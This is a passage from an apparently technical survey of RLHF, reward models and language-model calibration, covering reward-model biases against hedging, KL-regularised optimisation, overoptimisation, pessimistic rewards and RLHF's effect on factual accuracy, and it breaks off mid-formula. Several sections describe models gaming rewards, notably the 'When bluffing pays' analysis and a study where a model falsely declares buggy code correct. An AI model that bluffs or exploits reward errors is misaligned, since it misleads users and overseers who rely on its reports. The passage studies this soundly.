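Leng and colleagues started from SFT versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B and trained them on 20,480 prompts. They tested each model on six question sets covering school mathematics, science, common sense, misconceptions (TruthfulQA), counting objects and professional knowledge. The models answered each set once directly and once after reasoning step by step, giving 12 tests per model. The table shows the averages over those tests, calculated from the published results.

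| Training | Llama-3 accuracy | Llama-3 ECE | Llama-3 AUROC | Mistral accuracy | Mistral ECE | Mistral AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 54.9% | 0.387 | 0.560 | 58.5% | 0.369 | 0.560 |
| Ordinary PPO | 59.2% | 0.355 | 0.562 | 59.5% | 0.369 | 0.548 |
| PPO with confidence prompts | 58.8% | 0.403 | 0.522 | 59.6% | 0.373 | 0.545 |
| PPO-M | 60.2% | 0.315 | 0.564 | 59.6% | 0.299 | 0.559 |
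| PPO-C | 59.7% | 0.271 | 0.558 | 59.7% | 0.324 | 0.568 |

According to Leng and colleagues, ordinary PPO left the models worse calibrated than SFT, with higher ECE and lower AUROC. Their figures for Llama-3 don't support this, since ECE fell in 9 of the 12 tests. The paper's first version, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), has the same claim and figures but a different formula for PPO-C.

Higher accuracy explains the fall in ECE. When a model is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. If it is underconfident in some bins, the sum is only an upper limit on its average confidence. For Llama-3, the sum rose in all 12 tests, from 93.6% to 94.7% on average, so the model probably became more confident. ECE still fell by about 3.3 percentage points because accuracy rose by 4.4 points.

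Ordinary PPO made Llama-3 more accurate but left its confidence no more or less useful for identifying mistakes. AUROC rose in six tests and fell in six, and its average hardly changed. The claim of degradation fits Mistral better, since its AUROC fell in nine tests and its ECE rose in eight, though the ECE increases were so small that the average stayed the same.

Ordinary PPO is also a weak test of whether the reward model's bias causes overconfidence, because its training prompts never asked for a confidence score. The runs in the third row of the table are a better test, because a quarter of their single-turn prompts asked for one and the uncorrected reward model scored the replies. In these runs, the sum of ECE and accuracy for Llama-3 reached 99%. On counting objects, its AUROC was exactly 0.5, as if it had stated the same confidence every time. This is good evidence that the bias carries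 over to the policy when training prompts ask for confidence scores.

Both corrections lowered average ECE on both models while keeping the gain in accuracy. Scores on two tests of general conversation stayed close to those of ordinary PPO. Leng and colleagues also report consistently higher AUROC, but on Llama-3, PPO-M beat ordinary PPO on that measure in only 5 of 12 tests. The corrections mainly lowered the models' confidence on right and wrong answers alike.

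A version for DPO had a larger effect. It adds the two terms of the PPO-M loss to the usual DPO loss, so the policy itself learns to express high confidence after preferred answers and low confidence after rejected ones. It cut average ECE from 0.362 to 0.224 and raised AUROC from 0.558 to 0.633 in a Mistral model already trained with DPO. Ordinary DPO on the same extra data raised AUROC only to 0.575, so most of the AUROC gain came from the confidence terms.

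### Hedged answers

Most people express doubt in words, not as a number out of ten. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They argue that a reward model able to do the task should order the answers like this:

$$r(\text{right}) \ge r(\text{right, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong}).$$

The Brier score gives the same order. If a plain answer is treated as 0.9 confidence and a hedged one as 0.6, the penalties are 0.01 for a plain correct answer, 0.16 for a hedged correct answer, 0.36 for a hedged wrong answer and 0.81 for a plain wrong answer.

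The questions came from four multiple-choice sets on school mathematics, academic subjects, general knowledge and reasoning. Plain answers took the form "The answer is", followed by one of the options, so right and wrong answers differed only in content. This makes it a stricter test of facts than RewardBench 2. The table's middle column averages the published results for the four sets, and the first column adds back the published penalty for hedging.

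| Reward model | Right beats wrong | Hedged right beats wrong | Hedged right beats wrong, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 76% | 53% | 74% |
| Allen Institute Llama-8B | 75% | 52% | 75% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 73% | 46% | 72% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 59% | 28% | 60% |
| DeBERTa (an older model) | 50% | 40% | 49% |

Hedging the right answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. The top model on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard scored an unhedged wrong answer above a hedged right one more than half the time. Training seems to have amplified labellers' mild dislike of hedging, which can hardly explain so large a penalty by itself.

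When both answers were wrong, the reward models usually scored the unhedged one higher too. On school mathematics, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged answer higher in only 0.7% of cases. The Allen Institute model was an exception on general knowledge, where it scored the hedged answer higher 63% of the time.

### Removing a direction from the activations

Fein and colleagues corrected the reward models without retraining them. They collected the hidden state h at the last token for many pairs of answers that differed only in hedging. The average for hedged answers minus the average for plain ones, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p. They then removed part or all of each hidden state's component along that direction,

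$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p,$$

where α = 1 removes all of it. In a reward model that computes r = w · h + b, the new score is

$$r' = r - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)(w \cdot p).$$

Suppose the hedged answer "1879" scores 0.2 and the plain answer "1878" scores 0.9. If p · h is 1.5 for the hedged answer and 0 for the plain one, and w · p is −0.6, full removal adds 0.9 to the hedged answer's score and leaves the plain answer's score unchanged. The hedged answer, which gives the right year, then scores 1.1, higher than the plain answer's 0.9.

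The correction removed almost all of the penalty, as the last column of the table shows. It also did more than make the reward models favour hedging. On academic subjects, Skywork-Llama-8B had scored a plain right answer above a hedged one about 99% of the time, whether or not it could rank the right answer above the wrong one. After the correction, it scored the plain answer higher 65% of the time when its ranking was right and 34% when it was wrong. The hidden state evidently held some information about which answers the network could rank correctly, and the bias had masked it.

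Confidence labels were harder to correct. Fein and colleagues appended "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and measured the rank correlation between the highest-scoring label and correctness. Fully removing the direction raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B because the direction also carried useful information. Removing half of it left the Llama model at 0.35. A developer would therefore need some answers of known correctness to decide how much to remove.

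Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1% after the hedging correction. (The formal test allowed a loss of up to 5 points, as much as separates the top five models, but the actual average is more reassuring than the test.)

The method also worked, though less completely, on biases about length and the position of an answer in a list. On school mathematics, padding the right answer to about 480 words raised the old DeBERTa model's accuracy from 50% to 84%. Developers of newer reward models had trained against this length bias and overcorrected. The same padding lowered the Allen Institute model's accuracy from 81% to 56%, and removing the length direction brought it back up to 76%.

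Two biases were hard to remove, and the first is agreement with the user. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model got right, then added a user's wrong suggestion to the prompt. With the suggestion added, Skywork-Qwen-8B scored the wrong answer higher 24% of the time, the Allen Institute model 58% and DeBERTa 63%. On the reasoning questions, removing a direction for agreement reduced the share of wrong suggestions that Skywork-Qwen-8B followed from 37% to 16%. But on questions the model had originally got wrong, the share of right suggestions it followed also fell, from 57% to 17%. Agreeing is often correct, so removing the tendency to agree also removes something useful.

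Every reward model also gave somewhat higher or lower scores to text that resembled the output of particular language models. The correlations between score and resemblance averaged about 0.1 but reached 0.37 for one pairing of reward model and language model. Fein and colleagues didn't expect a single direction to fix this, because style is hard to separate from content and varies with the prompt.

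### Vagueness and other surface features

A policy can avoid false statements by saying very little. For example, "The Tay Bridge collapsed in the Victorian era for a variety of reasons" is accurate but doesn't give the date. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models favour vagueness, length, lists, jargon and flattery. They had GPT-4o rewrite answers to add one feature at a time, then rewrite them again without it, so that any artefacts of rewriting would appear in both versions. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs.

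Four reward models trained on the same public data disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs on average. Bharadwaj and colleagues call this disagreement "miscalibration", though it doesn't involve predicted probabilities. Disagreement was over 50% for vagueness and jargon. It was lowest for lists, which the reward models scored highly and people also liked.

The training data contained a milder form of some of these preferences. Labellers had chosen the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two used it. Across the five features, the average correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people on the rewritten pairs.

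They tried to correct this with more training data. They took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, added the feature to the rejected answer, and kept the original label, which made the feature more common among rejected answers. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The reward models already favoured flattery less often than people did, and the new data widened that gap. As with length, a correction that assumes a feature is always bad can create the opposite bias.

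### When the answers change

All these tests use a fixed collection of answers, but training a policy changes which answers the reward model has to score. Choosing among finished answers has this effect too. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. Suppose 1% of answers contain a flourish that earns a very high score regardless of the facts. The flourish would barely affect the results of a test on random answers, but with 64 answers to choose from, the chance that at least one contains it is 1 − 0.99⁶⁴, or 47%.

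Reinforcement learning goes further, because it makes high-scoring answers more common. Let the reward model be right on 95% of pairs without the flourish and on none with it. If q is the share of pairs with the flourish, its accuracy is

$$0.95\,(1-q).$$

At q = 1%, accuracy is 94%, an excellent result. If training raises q to 60%, accuracy falls to 38%, even though the reward model has not changed. The next section covers this problem, which is called overoptimisation.

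Benchmarks predict how well a reward model will work in best-of-N sampling better than they predict how well it will work in PPO training. In *RM-Bench* (2024), reward models with higher benchmark scores also chose better answers to programming and mathematics problems in best-of-N sampling. Malik and colleagues found a strong correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-N performance. For PPO, they call the benchmark a helpful signal but warn against simply choosing the reward model with the highest score. Performance could drop sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different base model families.

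Fixing a bias in the reward model does not guarantee a better policy. Fein and colleagues tried their length correction in best-of-64 sampling on mathematics problems, where it raised accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, but they didn't train any policies. To find out whether a reward model still works during training, developers must sample new answers from the current policy, have people check the facts in them, and rerun the tests.

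## Training the language model on the reward

A reward model is reliable only for answers like those it learned from, so developers don't let the policy chase its scores without limit. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, usually a frozen copy of the SFT model. For a prompt x, they look for the policy π that maximises

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr]-\beta\sum_y \pi(y|x)\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

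The first term is the policy's average score. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer has become, averaged over the policy's answers. It is measured in nats and is zero if the policy has not changed from the reference. If β is 0.5, a policy that moves one nat further from the reference must gain more than 0.5 in average score to increase the objective.

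### The optimum

This problem has an exact solution. Write Z(x) for the sum of π_ref(y|x)·e^(r(x,y)/β) over all answers, and define

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Moving r inside the logarithm then turns the objective into

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

Z(x) doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore π*, which multiplies each reference probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

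GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare two answers at a time, which removes Z(x):

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}+\frac{r_A-r_B}{\beta}.$$

Suppose 1879 and 1878 are the only possible answers to the Tay Bridge question, with reference probabilities of 65% and 35%. Hurried labelling has led to reward scores of 0.6 for 1879 and 1.4 for 1878. At β = 0.5, the gap of 0.8 multiplies the odds of 1878 by e^(0.8/0.5) = e^1.6, or about 5, which raises its probability from 35% to 73%.

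If two answers have equal scores, their relative odds stay the same at every β. A reward model that gives the right and wrong year equal scores therefore does nothing to correct the policy. A right answer that starts with a probability of one in a thousand needs a score 6.9β above the alternatives to reach even odds. At β = 0.5 that gap is about 3.5, which corresponds to labellers preferring the right answer 97% of the time.

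Small values of β turn slight preferences into near certainties. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that, at a commonly used β of 0.001, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better-scoring of two answers that were equally likely before training more than 10^43 times as probable as the other. The other answer's probability is then zero for any practical purpose, although *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from the same formula that a KL penalty prevents collapse because no probability falls to exactly zero. It is more accurate to say, as *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does, that maximising expected reward creates the pressure to collapse and the penalty only opposes it.

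### PPO, best-of-n and DPO

Computing Z(x) would require listing every possible answer, which is infeasible, so developers approximate the optimum. PPO does this by trial and error. In each round, the policy writes answers to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. The training program then subtracts β log(π/π_ref) from each score (*Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), so an answer gets a lower score if the policy already makes it much more probable than the reference model does. A separate value network predicts the reward to expect at each point in the answer. PPO makes the answer's tokens more probable if the reward exceeds the prediction and less probable if it falls short. It also limits each update, typically by giving no credit for changing a token's probability by more than about 20% in one round. The updated policy then writes the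 answers for the next round.

Further rounds don't help once every answer has the same reward after the penalty. In the Tay Bridge example, the answer 1878 ends up with 1.4 − 0.37 = 1.03 and the answer 1879 with 0.6 + 0.43 = 1.03, so moving probability between them no longer raises the result.

Best-of-n sampling needs no further training, because the reward model simply picks the best of n answers from the reference policy. If no two answers tie, its divergence from the reference policy is at most

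$$\log n-\frac{n-1}{n},$$

which is 0.6 nats for n = 4 and 3.2 nats for n = 64. Only the order of the scores matters, so a gap of 0.01 counts as much as a gap of 5. If the model gives an answer 60% of the time and that answer scores highest, best-of-3 returns it 1 − 0.4³ = 94% of the time.

DPO trains the policy directly on the comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula for the optimum to express the reward in terms of the policy:

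$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model takes the difference. With y_w for the preferred answer and y_l for the rejected one, the loss becomes

$$L=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right).$$

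Training therefore needs the comparisons, the policy and the reference policy, but no separate reward model and no new answers. The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, so it can fall while both answers become less probable. The lost probability then goes to answers that no labeller compared, such as one that gives a third year for the bridge.

Best-of-n suits a developer who wants to test a reward model quickly or cannot retrain the policy, but it requires generating n answers to every question. DPO suits a fixed set of comparisons and limited computing resources. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits it with simpler and more stable training, and Rafailov and colleagues found it at least as good as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. PPO and similar algorithms need more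 computation, but they can score the policy's current answers instead of an earlier model's. They can also use rewards that don't come from comparisons, such as a program that checks an answer.

### How the optimum distorts confidence

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 60% and answer B 40% on every question in a set, and A is right on 60% of them. Its token confidence is perfectly calibrated. If labellers prefer the style of A, the reward model may score it 1 point higher on every question, whether or not it is right. At β = 0.5, the odds of A then rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × e² ≈ 11.1, a probability of 92%, although A is still right on only 60% of the questions.

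| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 60% | 92% |
| Accuracy when the model gives its most probable answer | 60% | 60% |
| Accuracy when the model samples its answer | 52% | 58% |
| ECE of the most probable answer | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| Brier score of the most probable answer | 0.24 | 0.34 |

Sampled answers become more accurate because the model now gives A more often, even though the reward contains no information about which answer is right. A developer who measured only accuracy would see a 6-point improvement and miss the damage to calibration.

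Sharpening does no such harm when the reward is higher for correct answers. If the right answer always scored 1 point higher, the probability of A would rise to 92% where A is right, and the probability of B would rise to 83% where B is right. The most probable answer would then be right every time, and the model would be slightly underconfident.

The size of the effect depends on the direction in which the divergence is measured. GRPO is an algorithm similar to PPO that replaces the value network with the average reward of a group of answers. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that it may in practice penalise KL(π_ref‖π) instead of KL(π‖π_ref). By their formula for that case, A would rise to 85% in this example, still far above 60%.

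Even an unbiased and perfectly fitted reward model can produce overconfidence. If 70% of labellers prefer one answer to another, the fitted gap is 0.847. Starting from even odds, the optimal policy gives the preferred answer 70% of the time at β = 1, 84% at β = 0.5 and 99.98% at β = 0.1. (Xiao and colleagues, 2024, call the extreme case preference collapse.)

### When one temperature can undo the distortion

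A temperature T divides a model's log-odds by T, so values above 1 make it less confident. Let L be the log-odds of A over B before training and Δ the reward gap. Training changes the log-odds to L + Δ/β, and one temperature restores the original value on every question only if

$$\frac{L+\Delta/\beta}{T}=L,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \Delta=\beta\,(T-1)\,L.$$

In other words, the reward gaps must be proportional to the original log-odds. For the 60% example, the right temperature is 2.405/0.405 = 5.93. The table applies the same temperature to other questions, again at β = 0.5.

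| Probability of A before training | Reward gap | After training | After dividing by T = 5.93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 92% | 60% |
| 90% | 5.42 | over 99.99% | 90% |
| 90% | 1 | 98.5% | 67% |
| 60% | −1 | 17% | 43% |

In the second row, the gap is proportional, so the temperature corrects the model's confidence. In the third row, 90% confidence was justified, but the model ends up at 67%. In the last row, training has reversed the order of the answers, which no positive temperature can undo.

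Proportional gaps could arise if labellers prefer familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and model the reward as true quality plus α log π_ref. For answers of equal quality, the reward gap is then αL, and a temperature of 1 + α/β undoes the sharpening exactly. To measure α, they took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public dataset, with both answers in each pair rated equally correct. People tended to rate the more typical answer as more helpful, and α was 0.57 using one base model's probabilities and 0.65 using another's. These values depend on the rating scale and on averaging probabilities per token, so they can't be used directly in the temperature formula. But a reward model that also favours plain statements, length or agreement adds gaps unrelated to L.

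Another limitation of temperature is that language models apply it to each token rather than to the whole answer. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that the two are different. Suppose answer A has one possible wording, with a probability of 45%, and answer B has two equally likely wordings, which share the other 55% and start with the same token, different from A's. Squaring the probabilities of the three texts and rescaling them raises A to 57%. Applying a temperature of 2 to whole texts would then return A to 45%, but applying it to each token only lowers A to 54%. The two methods agree when the answer is a single token.

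One experiment suggests that a single temperature may achieve little. *Sample What You Say* (2026) tested whether a 1.5-billion-parameter model could produce outcomes at specified frequencies. The best global temperature, 2.76, removed 13% of the error, and choosing the best temperature for each target removed only 19%. The task did not involve facts, however, and larger models may behave differently.

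### When bluffing pays

Stated confidence depends on which kind of answer earns more. Let a confident answer earn 1 if it is right or if its error goes unnoticed, and −1 if the labeller detects an error. A hedged answer earns h either way. If the model is right with probability p and labellers detect errors with probability d, a confident answer earns on average

$$p+(1-p)\bigl[(1-d)-d\bigr]=1-2d(1-p).$$

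This exceeds h when

$$p>1-\frac{1-h}{2d}.$$

With h = 0.5, the model should answer confidently above these thresholds:

| Share of errors that labellers detect | Confidence pays when the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|
| 100% | 75% |
| 60% | 58% |
| 30% | 17% |
| 25% or less | 0% |

If labellers detect every error, the model gets more reward for hedging unless it is fairly sure of its answer. If they detect 30% of errors, it gets more reward for stating its answer as fact even when it has only a one-in-five chance of being right. If d were 0.09, roughly the most that Hosking and colleagues' figures allow for assertive answers, a confident answer certain to be wrong would earn 0.82, so labellers would have to value hedging at more than 0.82 to discourage such answers.

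The KL penalty makes the change gradual. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time and hedges in 80% of its answers, and labellers detect 30% of its errors. Confident answers receive an average reward of 0.64, which is 0.14 more than hedged ones. At β = 0.05, this small difference raises the share of confident answers from 20% to 80%. If labellers detected every error, confident answers would average −0.2 and practically disappear.

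This model assumes that p stays fixed during training. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies a case in which the honest option improves with practice. A language model judges whether a Python function is correct. It can either say that the function has a bug and give an input on which it fails, which a program can check, or say that the function is correct. The second answer earns the reward even when the function has a bug, as long as the available tests miss it. Training favours this bluff when it earns the reward more often than an honest search for a failing input, but the searches also become more successful as training goes on. When rewards were random instead, the searches did not improve. The outcome therefore depends on whether the searches become successful enough before training settles on the bluff. Honesty probably fares worse on questions answered from memory, since practice at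 answering doesn't supply a date that the model never learned.

### Overoptimisation

The reward model's biases discussed so far are fixed, but optimisation also pushes the language model towards answers on which the reward model's errors are largest. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the result in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, to judge 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these judgements, optimised policies against the proxies, and tracked how the gold score changed.

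The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With s for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

$$R=s(a-bs)\ \text{ for best-of-}n,\qquad R=s(a-b\log s)\ \text{ for reinforcement learning},$$

where a and b depend on the proxy. If a = 1 and b = 0.2, for example, best-of-n peaks at s = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples per question. At s = 5 the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

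Random noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall by itself. If noise and true quality are independent and follow bell curves with equal variance, each extra point of proxy score still adds half a point of real quality on average. A decline requires a different kind of error, such as one that becomes large for unusual answers.

Larger proxies and more comparisons delayed the fall. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance, and repeating the same data four times did not improve them. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same score, so a safe number of nats for one method is a poor guide to the safe number for the other.

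The KL penalty made the gold score settle earlier, but at any given divergence the score was no higher than without the penalty, so the effect resembled stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on their settings.

DPO also overoptimises, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fitted DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse.

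Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much divergence a given number of comparisons can support. In their theoretical model, the true scores of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation τ. With M comparisons, a fraction q of answers relevant to any one prompt, and a budget of K nats, the gain in true score is at most

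$$\tau\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2qM)\}}.$$

Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise this ceiling and risks exploiting errors in the reward model. More data raises the ceiling slowly. With q = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the supported budget from 7.1 to 13.3 nats and the ceiling on the gain by 37%.

They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. A curve in √(log M) explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score. A curve in log M fit almost as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than for the exact formula. They tested only best-of-n and a reweighting of finished answers, and left human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

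All this work measures quality with another model's scores, which are not the same as factual accuracy. If the gold model also gives high scores to confident mistakes, factual accuracy could start to fall while the gold score is still rising.

### Lowering uncertain rewards

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) attributes overoptimisation to RLHF and DPO treating an estimated reward as exact. The usual remedy is pessimism, which lowers the reward of answers whose scores are uncertain. Developers can estimate the uncertainty by training several reward models and measuring how much their scores differ. They can then set the reward to the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance.

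*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives all three rules from one formula,

$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{-r/\beta}\bigr],$$

where the expectation runs over the reward models. The formula approaches the average for large β and the lowest score for small β. If the scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², it gives μ − σ²/(2β). Suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer at 2 and the other two score it at −1:

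| β | Pessimistic reward | Mean minus σ²/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | −0.20 | −0.04 |
| 0.2 | −0.68 | −2.20 |

The average is 1.4, so even two models that score much lower than the rest can remove most of the reward. At β = 0.2, the variance rule gives a reward below −1, which makes little sense because no model gave a score lower than −1. The KL penalty and the pessimism can use different values of β. Pessimism is a choice to guard against exploitation, not a mathematical requirement, and a Bayesian version of the argument reverses the signs and raises uncertain rewards.

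Other methods avoid the extra computation of several full reward models. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises answers whose internal representations are unlike those of the SFT model's answers. *RewardUQ* compared several ways of estimating uncertainty and found that the size of the network and its starting checkpoint mattered most. Starting from a model already tuned for reward modelling, which most earlier work had not done, gave better results.

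Pessimism helps only when the reward models disagree, so it protects against gaps in the data but not against mistakes that labellers share. If 60% of labellers prefer a confident "1878", ten reward models trained on their choices may all score it higher, and the variance between their scores will be close to zero. Pessimism could also penalise hedging if hedged answers are so rare in the comparisons that their scores are uncertain.

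### Choosing β and when to stop

β has no meaning apart from the scale of the rewards, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. With a well-fitted Bradley–Terry reward, β = 1 is a natural reference point, because training then multiplies the odds of an answer by the odds with which labellers prefer it. At β = 0.1, it multiplies them by the tenth power of those odds. A developer can also work backwards from a tolerable change. If a 60–40 split among labellers should no more than double the odds of the preferred answer, β must be at least 0.405/log 2 = 0.58. Such a cautious value may leave much of the possible improvement in helpfulness unrealised, so in practice developers try several values and compare the results.

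For best-of-n, the equivalent decision is the size of n. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found that tuning n reduced overoptimisation, as did tuning a softer version that picks one of the n answers at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely to be picked.

The reward itself cannot show when to stop, because it keeps rising after quality has started to fall. Developers need to save the policy at intervals and test each version on factual questions with known answers. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) recommends reporting how often a model hedges and how often it is wrong but confident, as well as its accuracy. Otherwise a change in accuracy may mean only that the model has become more or less willing to guess. The invented results below show why:

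| KL divergence | Average reward | Right | Wrong and confident | Hedged or declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | 0.0 | 55% | 25% | 20% |
| 2 nats | 0.8 | 60% | 24% | 16% |
| 6 nats | 1.5 | 61% | 31% | 8% |
| 12 nats | 2.1 | 58% | 40% | 2% |

The last version has the highest reward, and the third is the most accurate. But between 2 and 6 nats, right answers rise by one per hundred questions while confident mistakes rise by seven. If a right answer is worth 1, a confident mistake −2 and anything else 0, the second version is the best by a wide margin.

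Developers should also track average confidence, the Brier score and AUROC separately for token confidence and stated confidence, because sharpening may show up only in token confidence and bluffing mainly in the wording. People should check some of the highest-scoring new answers for errors, since overoptimisation appears there first.

With 500 test questions, an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about 2 points, so the difference between 60% and 61% in the table could easily be chance. Choosing the best of many saved versions is a kind of best-of-n, and it favours a version that scored well on the test by chance. The final figures should therefore come from questions that were not used to make the choice.

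## Does the training make answers more accurate?

Researchers have to test the same model before and after RLHF to isolate its effect on accuracy. Few have published such comparisons, and their results conflict.

### InstructGPT and GPT-4

Ouyang and colleagues tested GPT-3, the SFT model and two versions trained with PPO. For the second, which they call InstructGPT, they mixed pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. The table gives results for the 175-billion-parameter models on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions such as "Can coughing effectively stop a heart attack?" Each prompt began with six example questions and answers, and specially trained models graded the replies.

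| Model | True and informative | True but uninformative | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 25.1% | 3.3% | 71.6% |
| SFT | 27.1% | 24.4% | 48.5% |
| PPO | 75.2% | 0.3% | 24.5% |
| PPO with pretraining text (InstructGPT) | 68.9% | 2.3% | 28.8% |

On this test, SFT cut false answers by about a third, but almost entirely by replacing them with uninformative ones. RLHF with PPO then halved the remaining false answers and nearly tripled the number of answers that were both true and informative.

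The size of the gain depended on the prompt. When the prompt also told the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain, InstructGPT gave true and informative answers 31.5% of the time, compared with 24.2% for GPT-3. That is a smaller gain than in Ouyang and colleagues' summary, which says InstructGPT gives such answers about twice as often. Their smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

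A model that has read both a myth and its correction can score better on TruthfulQA by choosing the correction more often, without learning anything new. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the post that announced InstructGPT, describes the training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had, because the training used less than 2% as much computation and data as pretraining.

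The results were different for tasks such as summarization, where the prompt already contains the facts. OpenAI reported invented content in 41% of GPT-3's answers, 8% of the SFT model's and 17% of InstructGPT's (21% in the paper). The improvement came entirely from SFT, and RLHF reversed part of it. One possible reason is that labellers prioritized helpfulness when comparing answers, and a fuller summary can seem more helpful while giving the model more chances to invent content.

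PPO also lowered scores on SQuAD and DROP, two tests of answering questions from a passage. Ouyang and colleagues raised the KL penalty to 100 times its usual weight, but this didn't restore the scores. Mixing in pretraining text worked better, but InstructGPT still trailed GPT-3 on both tests.

A year later, *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported larger gains. To reduce hallucination, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on data from earlier models such as ChatGPT, including comparisons made for that purpose. On internal tests, GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding false statements about the world, and 29 points higher at avoiding invented content when the prompt contained the facts.

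These figures come from two different pretrained models, so they don't separate the effect of training on human comparisons from that of starting with a stronger model. The test of statements about the world probably also favoured GPT-4, because OpenAI built the test from real-world data that had been flagged as not factual. If the flagged data were mostly mistakes by earlier models, a new model with the same overall error rate would score better on it by making different mistakes.

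### Longer answers with more false claims

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found that ordinary training can increase the number of false claims in long answers. They fine-tuned Llama-2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on 3,200 answers written by people, and then trained it with DPO. The fine-tuned model, rather than human labellers, supplied the comparisons for DPO by rating its own answers on how well they followed the instruction.

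The accuracy scores come from FActScore, an automatic method that splits an answer into single claims, checks each one, and calculates the share that are true. The test sets were biographies of 183 people, 241 factual requests from a general benchmark (Alpaca Fact), and 141 requests from a collection called FAVA. Each cell shows the result before and after DPO.

| Test set | True claims per answer | False claims per answer | FActScore |
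|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 21.1 → 24.6 | 26.8 → 35.0 | 44.7% → 42.3% |
| Alpaca Fact | 16.7 → 22.9 | 29.0 → 34.6 | 38.6% → 41.6% |
| FAVA | 21.2 → 28.1 | 25.8 → 26.8 | 54.4% → 52.9% |

False claims rose on all three sets, but so did true ones, because the answers became 22% to 69% longer. Suppose an answer has n claims, of which a share a are true, and training adds m claims, of which a share b are true. The number of false claims rises by m(1 − b), which is more than zero unless every new claim is true. The share of true claims becomes

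$$\frac{an+bm}{n+m},$$

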